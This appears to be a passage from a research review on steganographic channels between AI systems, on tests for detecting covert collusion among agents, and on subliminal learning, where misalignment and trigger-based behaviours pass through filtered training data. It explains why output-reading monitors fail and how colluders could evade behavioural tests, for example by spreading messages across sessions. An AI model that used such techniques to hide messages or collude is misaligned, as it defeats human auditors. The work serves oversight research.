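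The measure also depends on an accurate model of ordinary outputs. Well-encrypted text looks like random bits, so if random bits count as ordinary, its relative entropy is zero. But Cachin points out that no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits.

An auditor should also keep the original outputs. Cachin's paper includes a standard result that deterministic processing cannot increase the relative entropy. Stripping comments and line breaks from proofs may remove a message, but it will never make one easier to detect.

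### When reading the outputs cannot work

When eliminating a covert channel would cost too much, the US Department of Defense's guide to such channels, known as the "Light Pink Book", recommends limiting the channel's bandwidth and auditing to detect any use of it. In the 2009 version of their paper, Hopper and colleagues prove that under certain conditions an auditor cannot detect that use.

Their theorem is that, for a sender who can draw samples from the ordinary outputs, secure steganography is possible if and only if one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two large primes, because recovering the primes from the product seems to be very hard. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them.

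"Secure" here means that no efficient test can tell outputs with hidden messages from ordinary ones noticeably better than guessing, even when the auditor lacks only the key. The auditor knows the hiding method and how likely every ordinary output is, and may even choose the messages for the sender to hide.

The sender must be able to sample what it would ordinarily say next, given everything it has said so far. This condition is unavoidable because any secure method already contains a program that produces ordinary-looking outputs. The sender must also have enough possible outputs to choose from. The original theorem required a minimum entropy of more than one bit in every block of output, while the 2009 version requires only that a probable alternative comes up occasionally.

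The sender and receiver usually share the key, but Hopper and colleagues also describe a public-key version in which only the receiver holds a secret. The sender uses a matching key that anyone may know, so an auditor who searches both systems for a shared secret might not find one.

Language models make the sampling condition easy to meet because they generate samples. A verifier doesn't prevent this, since a sender can discard the attempts that fail, and the rest are samples of ordinary verified outputs. But the theorem is about what a well-designed program can achieve, and it doesn't show that a language model would do this on its own initiative.

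When the conditions hold, an auditor who relies on reading outputs will find that those with a hidden message are as likely to look clean as those without one, so a clean result is no evidence either way. Reading more outputs or using a better model to read them won't change this, unless the model can break the cryptography.

The theorem is weaker when the sender has few alternatives. If only one output would pass the check, its content can't carry a message. The prover that picks the short proof nine times in ten has a minimum entropy of 0.15 bits per proof. Hopper and colleagues show that an auditor with enough samples can detect any general-purpose method that hides more bits per output than the minimum entropy. A general-purpose method would therefore need at least seven of these proofs to hide one bit securely.

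Concealment also fails if the sender misjudges what is normal. Hopper and colleagues call the sampling step the weakest point of their methods, because their proofs assume that it works perfectly. A person asked for several independent examples of an ordinary letter may not be able to produce them, and a real warden would exploit that. A model that only imagines a typical proof has the same problem, and could easily miss a pattern such as the OpenBSD compilers always using the same instruction.

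The auditor may not know what is normal either. Anwar and colleagues point out that an auditor can't collect examples of innocent reasoning from language models without already knowing which reasoning is innocent. What is normal also varies between models and changes with training. The same problem applies to proofs if the only examples come from the suspected system.

The theorem assumes an auditor who reads outputs without changing them. During the Second World War, postal censors sometimes deleted innocent-looking sentences at random in case they contained a message. An auditor who replaces every output with an independent draw from the ordinary distribution destroys any message in the originals, even an undetectable one.

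### Watching what the receiver does

People send hidden messages because they want the receiver to do something. An auditor can therefore look for a change in the receiver's behaviour, even if the messages themselves look ordinary. The steganographic gap does this by giving both models a task that the auditor has chosen. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, instead looks at the decisions an agent was already making. The test, published in October 2026, works on logged conversations:

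1. Take a prompt in which the suspected partner received a message, and run it five times to see what the partner does.
2. Reword the message without changing its meaning, and run the prompt five more times.
3. Do the same with an outsider, a fresh copy of the partner's model that has the public history but not the partner's private instructions or notes.
4. Measure how much the rewording changed each agent's actions, and subtract the outsider's change from the partner's.

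Suppose the partner keeps its price the same in all five replies to the original message, but in only one of five replies to the reworded one, so its change is 0.8. If the outsider changes its action in one reply out of five, its change is 0.2 and the gap is 0.6. Some replies vary by chance, so the test also runs the original message a second time and subtracts the difference between the two sets of replies to it.

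Denamganaï tried this in a simulated market with three sellers and three buyers. In some markets, one seller's private instructions explained that the first letter of another seller's messages signaled whether to hold or lower its price. A script wrote those messages, which were short remarks about the market. There were ten markets of each kind, and each row below covers 40 market hours. A separate AI monitor read every seller's messages and decided whether any sellers were colluding.

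| Market | Gap (95% interval) | Markets flagged by the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| No collusion | −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.04) | 9 of 10 |
| Shared reward, neutral messages | −0.01 (−0.13 to 0.10) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward, intention stated openly | −0.10 (−0.22 to 0.00) | 10 of 10 |
| Shared reward and code | 0.59 (0.41 to 0.75) | 6 of 10 |
| Code, with a stated intention that agrees | 0.48 (0.32 to 0.64) | 9 of 10 |
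| Code, with a stated intention that disagrees | 0.53 (0.30 to 0.74) | 9 of 10 |

The last two rows come from the same ten markets. The gap is clearly above zero in all three rows with a code, but not in the other three. The monitor did badly by comparison. It flagged nine of the ten honest markets because the unscripted sellers talked openly about minimum prices. A monitor that read only the scripted seller's messages reported no collusion in any of the 50 markets. It could not have recognised the code from those messages alone, because the script produced the same mix of messages with and without the code.

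The test raised no false alarm in the three kinds of market without a code. But each gap pools ten markets, so these results don't give a false-alarm rate for a single market, which an auditor of one system would need.

The test also can't detect some codes. If the sender signals through what it says rather than how it says it, rewording leaves the signal intact and the gap is zero. If the code comes from the model's weights, the outsider can read it too, and the gap shrinks. The test changes only the latest message, so it can miss a convention that depends on earlier ones. Agents that expect the test could arrange to authenticate their messages and ignore the reworded versions. The experiment used a scripted sender and a receiver that had been given the code, so it doesn't show how well the test would detect a code that two models had invented.

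Nobody has reported trying the test on formally verified outputs, though it looks easy to adapt. An auditor could replace a proof with another valid proof of the same theorem and see whether the suspected receiver behaves differently. The proof checker would guarantee that both proofs establish the same result. In the market experiment, a language model judged whether messages had the same meaning, and it recognised only 81 percent of a small set of pairs that did. An honest reader might also react to a change of proof, perhaps because it reuses a lemma, so the auditor would still need the comparison with an outsider.

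### Looking for collusion across many agents

*Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (Ghanem, August 2026) proposes a test for auditors who don't know which agents to suspect and can't rerun them, because the agents belong to different organisations. The test uses only the agents' messages, their use of software tools and the timing of their actions.

The test looks for a statistical link between what agents write and what happens afterwards, such as who wins an auction. It also shuffles which agent wrote which message. Without collusion, this shouldn't matter much, so a link that disappears after shuffling is suspicious. The test combines these results with statistics on wording, timing and tool use into a single score, then compares it with scores from runs known to be free of collusion. To get a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the auditor sets the threshold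 so that 99 percent of the clean runs fall below it.

That false-alarm rate may still be too high. If one run in a thousand involves collusion and the test catches every case, there will be about ten false alarms for each real one. Ghanem also considers a rate of 0.1 percent, but reliably setting the threshold for that rate takes about a thousand clean runs. These must resemble the runs under audit, and the auditor must be sure they are clean.

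Ghanem plans to try the test on auctions, peer review and code review, with groups of 4 to 16 agents. In each setting, an adversary would keep changing its code for up to eight rounds to avoid detection. The experiments have no results yet, and Ghanem states that the paper's performance figures are placeholders, so they are not evidence that the test works. None of the planned settings uses formally verified outputs. Code review comes closest, because its agents can run software tests. Ghanem expects it to be the hardest setting because comments and tool calls leave so much room for a code.

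The paper does include a mathematical limit that applies to any test of this kind. If the relative entropy of everything the auditor sees is ε, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits), then

detection rate ≤ false-alarm rate + √(ε / 2)

With ε = 0.005 and a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, no test can catch more than 6 percent of cases. If the auditor sees a random quarter of the colluders' messages, and the messages are independent of one another, the limit falls to 3.5 percent. An ε of 0.005 nats is about 0.007 bits, less than half of what the patient prover reveals with each proof. A sender facing a long audit therefore has to be far more patient than that prover, or imitate ordinary outputs far better.

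Ghanem identifies two further weaknesses. Colluders can spread a message over several sessions, and a test that examines each session separately tends to miss it. They can also signal by choosing which true thing to mention, which leaves little trace in the wording. For example, a reviewer might send one signal by opening with a paper's strengths and another by opening with its weaknesses.

All these behavioural tests work only if the message has an effect while the auditor is watching. Anwar and colleagues list this among the conditions for their method, along with being able to replay messages and observe the response safely. A message meant for a future training run has no effect during the audit, because the model it would influence does not exist yet.

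## Evidence that correct training data passes on a model's traits

The evidence that a model can pass on its traits through its outputs comes from experiments on distillation, in which a student model is trained on a teacher model's answers. Developers usually do this to get a cheaper model that can do most of what the teacher does. The student can learn from the teacher's text alone or from the probabilities the teacher assigned to each possible next token, which contain more information. For example, the text might show that the teacher wrote 372, while the probabilities also show that 371 was almost as likely. If a developer first filters the answers with a verifier, the student trains on verified outputs.

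### A love of owls in lists of numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning*, tested whether filtering keeps a teacher's traits out of its student. The peer-reviewed version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, appeared in Nature in April 2026. Their main experiment goes like this:

1. Start with a base model, the trained network from which both teacher and student will be made. Here it is a version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1.
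2. Turn one copy into the teacher by instructing it to love owls.
3. Ask the teacher to continue short lists of numbers.
4. Discard any answer that isn't a plain list of numbers in the requested format.
5. Train a fresh copy of the base model, the student, on the remaining lists. The student never sees the instruction about owls.
6. Ask the student about its favourite animal in many different ways.

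van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, reran the experiment with the original code and give typical sizes. Each teacher wrote 30,000 answers of up to ten numbers, and the student trained on 10,000 of those that passed the filter.

The students named their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, gave the same answers 12 percent of the time, so training on numbers alone doesn't produce the preference. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports a gain of 48 percentage points over the untrained model for owls.

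Misalignment, a tendency to act against what developers and users want, passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's lists, but a student trained on the filtered lists still gave harmful answers.

To check whether the filter had missed references to the trait, Cloud and colleagues read many examples themselves and asked language models to classify the data. Neither method reliably found the trait. Putting examples in a model's prompt instead of training on them didn't reveal the trait either. Running a copy of the receiver's model can expose some hidden codes, but a copy that only reads this data doesn't pick up what a copy trained on it would.

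The effect also depends on the base model. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model, but not one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the numbers had some general association with owls, both students should have picked it up. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did affect each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same earlier version. According to the Nature abstract, the base models must be the same or "behaviourally matched".

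Later work broadly supports the finding, although one of the three models that van der Weijden and colleagues tested showed almost no effect. Researchers disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) attributes the effect to a single direction in the model's internal activity, while *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes a model only through small added matrices.

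### Code and worked reasoning

The owl experiment provides little evidence about correct training data, because its filter accepts any list of numbers in the right format. Cloud and colleagues also ran versions with code and with worked solutions to maths problems, which are closer to the outputs that developers verify.

| Training data | Teacher's trait | What the filter removed | Check for correctness |
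|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Favourite animal or tree | Answers in the wrong format | Format only |
| Numbers | Misalignment | The same, plus numbers with bad associations | Format only |
| Code | Favourite animal or tree | References to the trait | None described |
| Worked maths | Misalignment | Incorrect responses and misaligned reasoning | Yes |

The trait passed in all four cases. In the code experiment, the filter looked for explicit or subtle references to the trait. In their summary, Cloud and colleagues do not mention running the programs or testing whether they did the task in the prompt. The result shows that code can pass on a preference after content filtering, but it does not show that verified code can do so.

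In the more informative maths experiment, the teacher was a model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code. It wrote out its reasoning for each problem, and Cloud and colleagues kept only solutions with a correct response and no sign of misalignment in the reasoning. The student still became misaligned. Students trained on solutions from aligned teachers did not become misaligned, so training on worked maths cannot be the cause. The title of Live Science's article, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, comes from a student's reply to a user who said she had had enough of her husband.

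Each of these solutions is a verified output under the simple specification that the response must be correct. A maths problem usually has many correct solutions, which differ in order, wording and intermediate steps. The misaligned teacher's solutions and the aligned teachers' solutions all met the specification, but they had different effects on the student.

This is good evidence that correct training data can still pass on a trait, but weaker evidence that the text's meaning played no part. Reasoning has far more meaning than a list of numbers, and the check for misaligned reasoning may have missed something. The comparison between base models would help settle this, but Cloud and colleagues report it only for numbers in their summary.

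They point out that a model may learn to cheat on its training tasks (known as reward hacking) if it trains on reasoning written by an earlier model that cheats, even if that reasoning looks harmless.

A similar transfer has happened outside the laboratory, though perhaps for a different reason. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans, who co-wrote the original work, describes a problem that Google DeepMind found in its Gemini models. Some rejected users' statements that it was 2026, and this behavior passed to another Gemini model even though the developers had filtered out examples of it. The two models were trained separately, so Evans suspects that the data contained subtle clues in its meaning that the filters missed.

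### Why a training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also prove a theorem about why traits pass between models with the same starting weights. It uses two standard ideas. A *loss* is a number that measures how far a model's outputs are from what the trainer wants, and a step of gradient descent changes the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. If the student's loss is the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument runs as follows:

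1. The teacher takes one small step that reduces some loss L, such as how unlikely the model finds the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl". Call the resulting change in its weights t.
2. The student trains on other inputs, such as lists of numbers. The teacher's step has slightly changed its outputs on these inputs too, by about Jt. Here J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
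3. The student takes one small step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. Its weights change by a positive multiple of JᵀJt. The same J appears in steps 2 and 3 because both models started from the same weights.
4. To see whether the two changes point in similar directions, multiply them together as vectors. The result is t · JᵀJt = ‖Jt‖², which is a square and therefore can't be negative.
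5. Moving along t reduces L, so the student's step reduces L as well, or at worst leaves it about the same.

A toy model with two weights, u and v, shows this. Its owl score is u + v and its number score is 2u − v. The teacher and student both start with u = 0 and v = 0. The teacher takes a training step that raises its owl score, to u = 0.1 and v = 0.1, which also raises its number score from 0 to 0.1. The student is then trained only to match the teacher's number score. The fastest way to raise its own number score is to increase u and decrease v by half as much, so a small step might take it to u = 0.02 and v = −0.01. This also raises its owl score from 0 to 0.01, still far below the teacher's 0.2.

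If the number score were v − 2u, the teacher's step would lower it, the student would copy the drop, and its owl score would rise by the same 0.01. If the number score were u − v, the teacher's step wouldn't change it and the student would learn nothing. This is why the theorem shows only that the student cannot move away from the teacher's trait. A student built differently, with an owl score of u + 3v, could take the same step as the first student and end up with an owl score of −0.01. It would move away from the teacher's trait, so the shared starting point matters.

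In replies to readers of their post, Cloud and colleagues explain that the theorem assumes single training steps, a student that learns from the teacher's probabilities, and unfiltered data. Their own experiments with language models met none of these conditions, and one member of the team added that he would not have predicted the experimental results from the theorem alone. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, therefore go further than the theorem when they conclude from it that any data from a teacher with a trait will carry the trait.

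For verified outputs, the theorem's assumption about filtering matters most. Suppose the base model includes the number 372 in 10 percent of its answers and the teacher includes it in 12 percent. If a filter discards half of the teacher's answers that contain 372 and keeps all the others, only 6.4 percent of the remaining answers contain it. A student trained on them would learn to write 372 less often than the base model does, which moves it away from the teacher on this point. A verifier could have the same effect if it happened to reject the kind of proof that a trait makes more common. The theorem therefore cannot guarantee that a trait will get through a verifier, and the evidence that traits do get through comes from experiments.

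The theorem also doesn't cover a whole training run. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes it as a local result, which holds near the shared starting weights and may fail once the teacher has moved far from them. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) studied many training steps in a small network. They used an experiment devised by Cloud and colleagues, in which the network has one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to recognise handwritten digits. The student then learns to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise, and never trains on a digit.

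The student could still recognise 55 percent of handwritten digits on average, compared with 10 percent for guessing. About 78 percent of its training steps pointed slightly towards better digit recognition, although the two directions were almost at right angles. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that pointed that way, accuracy fell to 10 percent, but the student matched the spare outputs as well as before. In this network, small effects accumulated over many training steps to produce the student's above-chance accuracy.

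### Choosing among faithful paraphrases

Two correct solutions to a maths problem can differ in content as well as wording. A March 2026 study by Gisler and colleagues comes closer to isolating wording, because every output had to mean the same as a given sentence.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 1,000 sentences unrelated to animals and two more sets of 1,000 that criticised dolphins or eagles. One reads, "Dolphins are vicious bullies who terrorize other sea-creatures." The teacher was GPT-4.1 nano, instructed to love a particular animal. It wrote many paraphrases of each sentence, with strict instructions to preserve the meaning and keep its own views out.

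A second model, GPT-4o-mini, then scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for how well it preserved the meaning, and Gisler and colleagues discarded any that scored 0.95 or below. This scoring rejected about 15 percent of the dolphin-loving model's paraphrases of unrelated sentences and 46 percent of its paraphrases of criticism. They also removed refusals, comments about the task and stray symbols. In the sentences unrelated to animals, they removed a long list of words that might hint at the animal, including "ocean" and "swim" for dolphins.

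The students were also copies of GPT-4.1 nano, and each trained on 10,000 accepted paraphrases. Control students trained on paraphrases that had passed the same filters but came from a teacher that hadn't been told to love anything. Gisler and colleagues asked every student 50 questions about its favourite animal, repeating each question 200 times. The table shows how many percentage points more often students chose an animal if their teacher had been told to love it.

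| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences criticising the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 19.1 | 18.1 |
| Eagle | 11.1 | 12.8 |
| Owl | 3.6 (not significant) | Not tested |
| Elephant | 2.6 | Not tested |
| Wolf | 2.1 | Not tested |

A student model trained on thousands of insults to dolphins developed a stronger preference for dolphins if the teacher model that phrased the insults preferred dolphins. Training on text about dolphins doesn't by itself explain this. A control student trained on a neutral teacher's versions of the same insults chose dolphins 34.4 percent of the time, compared with 31.8 percent for the untrained model, a difference that could easily be chance.

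The filter did make mistakes. The dolphin-loving model reversed a claim that many ecosystems would benefit more from "reallocating dolphin budgets", turning it into a call for "redirecting funds towards dolphins", and the first judge accepted the paraphrase. Gisler and colleagues therefore had a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, rescore samples from the dolphin and eagle experiments. It rejected about 1 to 2 percent of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found that 0.3 percent of the accepted dolphin criticisms and 0.1 percent of the eagle ones had become softer or reversed position. Such rare errors seem unlikely to explain an 18-point gain.

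However, both judges are language models, and no person systematically checked the paraphrases. The teachers' word choices also differed in ways that neither judge had reason to penalise. The eagle-loving teacher used "countless" 24 times in its paraphrases of unrelated sentences, while the neutral teacher used it once. Some of these differences may be accidental, because the students saw about ten paraphrases of each sentence and a single phrase could recur. But they show how much wording can vary while the meaning stays the same. The study also covers only one base model and one kind of trait, and it found little or no effect for three of the five animals.

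### Very small choices can be enough

Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Leaves Behavioral Shadows on Unrelated Decisions*, looked for everyday prompts on which a small base model was almost undecided between two ordinary words, such as "tie" and "jacket". They then gave the same prompts to a teacher, a copy of the base model with extra training in coding, and recorded which word it chose. They trained the student on 5,664 of these choices, none of which involved code.

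On a standard coding test, the student solved 51.2 percent of the problems. A control student solved 45.9 percent after training on the same words matched to the wrong prompts. The 95 percent interval for the 5.3-point difference is wide, from 1.2 to 9.6 points, but Zhang and colleagues repeated the experiment with five new teachers and got an average gain of 4.8 points.

Each choice between two words can carry at most one bit, so all 5,664 together carry at most 708 bytes, far too little to describe how to program. The choices probably determine which way training adjusts abilities the student already has. However, Zhang and colleagues selected prompts on which a small change in the teacher would show, and an ordinary set of training data would contain fewer such prompts.

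The amount of freedom in an output doesn't predict how strongly a trait will pass. Van der Weijden and colleagues repeated the animal experiment with three-, two- and one-digit numbers. The effect grew stronger as the numbers got shorter, although they had expected it to weaken because shorter numbers can carry less information (about 33 bits for ten single digits, compared with about 100 for ten three-digit numbers). This may be because the teacher's preference was concentrated in fewer tokens. An auditor can still count free choices to put an upper limit on how much a deliberate sender could encode, but a low count doesn't show that training on the outputs is safe.

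### Traits and messages

In all these experiments, a trait passes without the teacher choosing to send it. The owl and dolphin teachers had an instruction that ended "Imbue your answers with your love for the animal", but nobody told them to hide their preference in numbers or to influence a student. The misaligned teacher got its trait from training, and Cloud and colleagues found that animal preferences also pass when the teacher gets them from training.

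A message differs from a trait because the sender chooses its content and the receiver recovers it. None of these studies measures how many arbitrary bits a teacher could send to a student on request. When a reader asked about passing on a long made-up number, one of Cloud's co-authors predicted that a password of arbitrary length probably wouldn't transfer.

The results so far suggest that a sender would have poor control over which traits pass to the student. Cloud and colleagues failed to transmit a tendency to seek wealth, and teachers that preferred owls sometimes produced students that also preferred other birds. In van der Weijden and colleagues' tests on one version of Qwen2.5, students of teachers that preferred elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name their teacher's animal. But when the teacher preferred Donald Trump, a student built on the same model named him in 78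 percent of its answers, compared with 0.06 percent for the control.

Students may acquire a general tendency to mention an animal rather than a preference for it. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that studies with teachers that love an animal cannot distinguish between the two. A reader who repeated the owl experiment found some evidence for the general tendency. The student named the owl more often as its favourite animal, but also as its least favourite and when asked for any three-letter word.

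*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) comes closer to showing that training data can carry a chosen message. The researchers altered a teacher model's internal activity to favour a particular phrase, such as "AI is superior to humans", and then had it write random numbers. Student models trained on those numbers assigned the phrase a higher probability, although it generally stayed low. The researchers chose the phrase and altered the teacher themselves, so the study doesn't show that a model could do this on its own.

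In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to predict the four outputs of a small neural network from four input numbers. The network's weights were random, so no base model could already know its behaviour. The teacher's predictions explained 92 percent of the variation in the outputs. A student trained on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text explained 38 percent. Another student, trained on the text itself, learned to answer with four numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

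The second result matters more for verified outputs, because developers who publish a proof or program usually publish only the text. But enough text can carry some arbitrary content. Dubiński and colleagues also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on 4.5 million lists of numbers, a student answered such prompts in French 8.5 percent of the time, down from a peak of 17 percent. It never did so for prompts with a man's name or no name. A student that learned from probabilities instead reached 23.5 percent after only 90,000 lists. Such a rule could act as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger.

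People could exploit these effects deliberately even if models never do. Oskar Hollinsworth, who reviewed the original work for Nature, told Live Science that someone could give a model a hidden malicious goal, use it to write helpful training data and publish the data for others. He thinks the largest AI companies are more likely to cause harm by accident. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

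### No test yet on machine-checked proofs

No published experiment appears to have tested whether traits pass through machine-checked proofs or formally verified programs. The worked maths solutions are the nearest case. Van der Weijden and colleagues tried chess moves, which have exact rules, and found a weaker effect than with numbers. They checked that each move was written correctly but not that it was legal.

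Traits have passed through so many kinds of data that formal proofs would be a surprising exception. They have passed through numbers, code, worked maths and paraphrases, and Egan and colleagues report transfer through seven new tasks. A long proof also contains many choices of the kind Zhang and colleagues used, such as what to name a variable or which of two equivalent library results to cite.

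But proofs could transmit traits differently than numbers do. A proof checker may reject most of a model's attempts, and those that pass could be unusually similar to each other or unusually far from the model's normal style. Proofs also contain little ordinary language, which might weaken the transmission of some traits but not others. The experiments on numbers show that a trait can be transmitted without ordinary language, but they don't show how much of it would be transmitted after a strict checker filtered the data.

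Unlike an AI judge, a proof checker has no preferences to pass on. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that an AI judge can pass traits to a student through the scores it gives, even when the student trains only on its own outputs. A developer who uses a language model to decide whether a paraphrase is faithful or a program is well written may therefore have to consider the judge's traits as well as the teacher's.

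## Testing a training pipeline for transmitted traits

An auditor who needs to know whether traits pass through machine-checked proofs has to run an experiment. The basic design is to train one student on verified outputs from a teacher with a known trait and another on verified outputs from a teacher without it, then ask both students questions unrelated to the data. Studies from 2026 show that the result can change completely with the base model, the trait, the training method and even the prompt under which the student answers, so testing only one combination can easily miss a real effect.

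### One direction in the model's activity

When a language model reads text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour, for example to make it talk like a pirate. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* that a single steering vector accounts for most of the transfer from teacher to student.

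Their main experiment followed the owl experiment, with cats in place of owls and LoRA for the training. The teacher's vector is the average difference between its activations with the cat instruction and with a neutral one. The student's vector is the average difference between its activations and those of the untrained base model. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Blank and colleagues then intervened on each of them:

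- They removed the cat instruction and added the teacher's vector instead. Students trained on the resulting numbers still came to prefer cats.
- They kept the instruction but removed the vector from the teacher's activations. Almost no preference reached the student.
- They added the student's vector to an untrained model, which then named cats much more often.
- They reset the trained student's activations along its vector to the base model's values, which removed more than half of the effect.

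The results were similar when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text. They also held for a teacher whose preference for cats came from fine-tuning, although its students named cats only 19.2 percent of the time.

This account helps explain why some traits don't transfer. Blank and colleagues tried 16 animals. For raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs, adding the teacher's vector to the base model never made it name the animal, and students didn't pick up those preferences. An auditor can use the same check to choose a trait before paying for any training.

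It also fits the finding that the base model matters, because different models represent the same idea with different vectors. Students with the same Qwen2.5 base as the teacher named cats 67.7 percent of the time, compared with 2.0 percent for the base itself. For students built on four other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points.

Students also learned random vectors, which had no recognisable effect on what they said. Training can therefore make a student more like its teacher even when the student's answers look the same as before.

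### Is the effect an artefact of LoRA?

The rank of the small matrices that LoRA adds to a model limits how complicated a change they can make. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, a project of about 10,000 experiments, Nief, Fu and colleagues tested many animals at different ranks. The table shows how often Qwen2.5 students named their teacher's animal, in percent.

| Animal | Untrained | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 256 |
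|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 29.3 |
| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 2.1 |

An auditor who tested only cats at rank 8 would find a strong effect. At rank 128, the same auditor would conclude that training on numbers generated by a model that prefers cats reduces another model's preference for cats. Under full fine-tuning, which adjusts all the weights, the effect disappeared.

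Transmission also depended on the system prompt, the instruction a chat model receives before the user's first message. Students trained at rank 32 with Qwen's default prompt named wolves 50.4 percent of the time when tested with that prompt, but 12.9 percent of the time with an empty one. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile artefact and "an unstable channel for behavioral transmission".

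Blank and colleagues also found that animal preferences didn't transfer under full fine-tuning in three models, but they think the student still learns the teacher's vector, only too weakly for anyone to notice. When they gave the teacher a strong steering vector instead of an instruction, traits did transfer to fully fine-tuned students, though less often than with LoRA. Morgulis and Hewitt got the same result with their own steered teachers and concluded that the restriction to LoRA is not "fundamental".

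Researchers also disagree about whether transfer depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into changes to the weights. Blank and colleagues found that preferences transferred with Adam, which scales the step for each weight separately, but not with plain gradient descent, even when both fitted the data equally well. Nief and colleagues found similar transfer with both, but Blank and colleagues couldn't reproduce that result with the same settings. Morgulis and Hewitt got transfer with plain gradient descent after searching long enough for good settings, so some of the failures may come from poor settings.

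Neither account explains every result. Cloud and colleagues' small digit-recognition network shows the effect without LoRA, so the effect can't be purely a LoRA artefact. But Blank and colleagues found that a steering vector doesn't explain the transfer in that network either. The strongest results in large models came through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't disclose the method it uses.

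Researchers could separate the two readings by keeping the teacher and its instruction the same, training students with full fine-tuning on increasing amounts of its data, and measuring the students' activations as well as their answers. If the artefact reading is right, a student's activations should move no further along the teacher's vector than a control student's, however much data is used. If the other reading is right, the movement should grow with the data until the answers change too. The tests with steered teachers favour this other reading, but a strong steering vector produces a much larger signal than an instruction to love cats.

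*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), which includes datasets of up to a million examples, reports that regularization strengthens subliminal learning. Regularization is a family of methods that stop a model from fitting its training data too closely. A low LoRA rank also limits how closely a student can fit its data, so the two findings may be related.

An auditor can test a training pipeline before it is known whether trait transmission is an artefact of LoRA. If a developer trains with LoRA, any such artefact is a real property of that developer's models.

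### Other models and other tasks

Van der Weijden and colleagues tested three open model families, Qwen, Gemma and Ministral, with numbers and chess moves. They used ten favourite animals and added favourite actors and politicians. Qwen students picked up the most from their teachers, Gemma students less, and Ministral students almost nothing. A developer who tested only Ministral might have concluded that the training method was safe.

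Inspecting the data wouldn't have revealed the trait. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell a panda-loving teacher's number lists from a neutral teacher's. Given one list from each, it would have correctly identified the panda-loving teacher's list about 53 percent of the time, barely better than guessing.

The chess experiment also shows that verified data can be hard to collect. In early trials, even a model with an ordinary prompt rarely wrote a fully legal continuation, so a verifier that checked legality would have left almost nothing to train on. Small open models take little compute to experiment with, but an auditor working with proofs needs a base model whose proofs pass the checker often enough to fill a training set.

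### When a different trait arrives

A student can also pick up a trait related to the teacher's. In *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, Zhao and Zhong (2026) gave each teacher a favourite from a set of 30 colours, cities and animals, then measured how training changed the student's probability of giving each of the 30 answers. They tested five open models and several kinds of data. In 678 of 900 cases, another answer gained more probability than the teacher's favourite.

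In one case the teacher had a preference for vermilion. Its student was about 54,000 times more likely than a control student to answer "red" and 500 times more likely to answer "scarlet", but only 1.2 times more likely to answer "vermilion". A test that counted only "vermilion" would have detected almost no change. These ratios come from log-probabilities averaged over ten questions, and "red" started from a very low probability.

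One of Zhao and Zhong's datasets comes close to verified outputs. Teachers with different favourite animals each solved school maths problems four times, and Zhao and Zhong kept only solutions with the correct final answer. They grouped the animals by type and habitat. Training on a teacher's solutions made animals from that teacher's group about three times as likely relative to the others, even after excluding the teacher's own animal and adjusting for overall differences between teachers and between answers. They removed sentences that mentioned the teacher's favourite, but words about related animals may have survived, so some of the effect could come from the ordinary meaning of the text. They also trained only one student per teacher.

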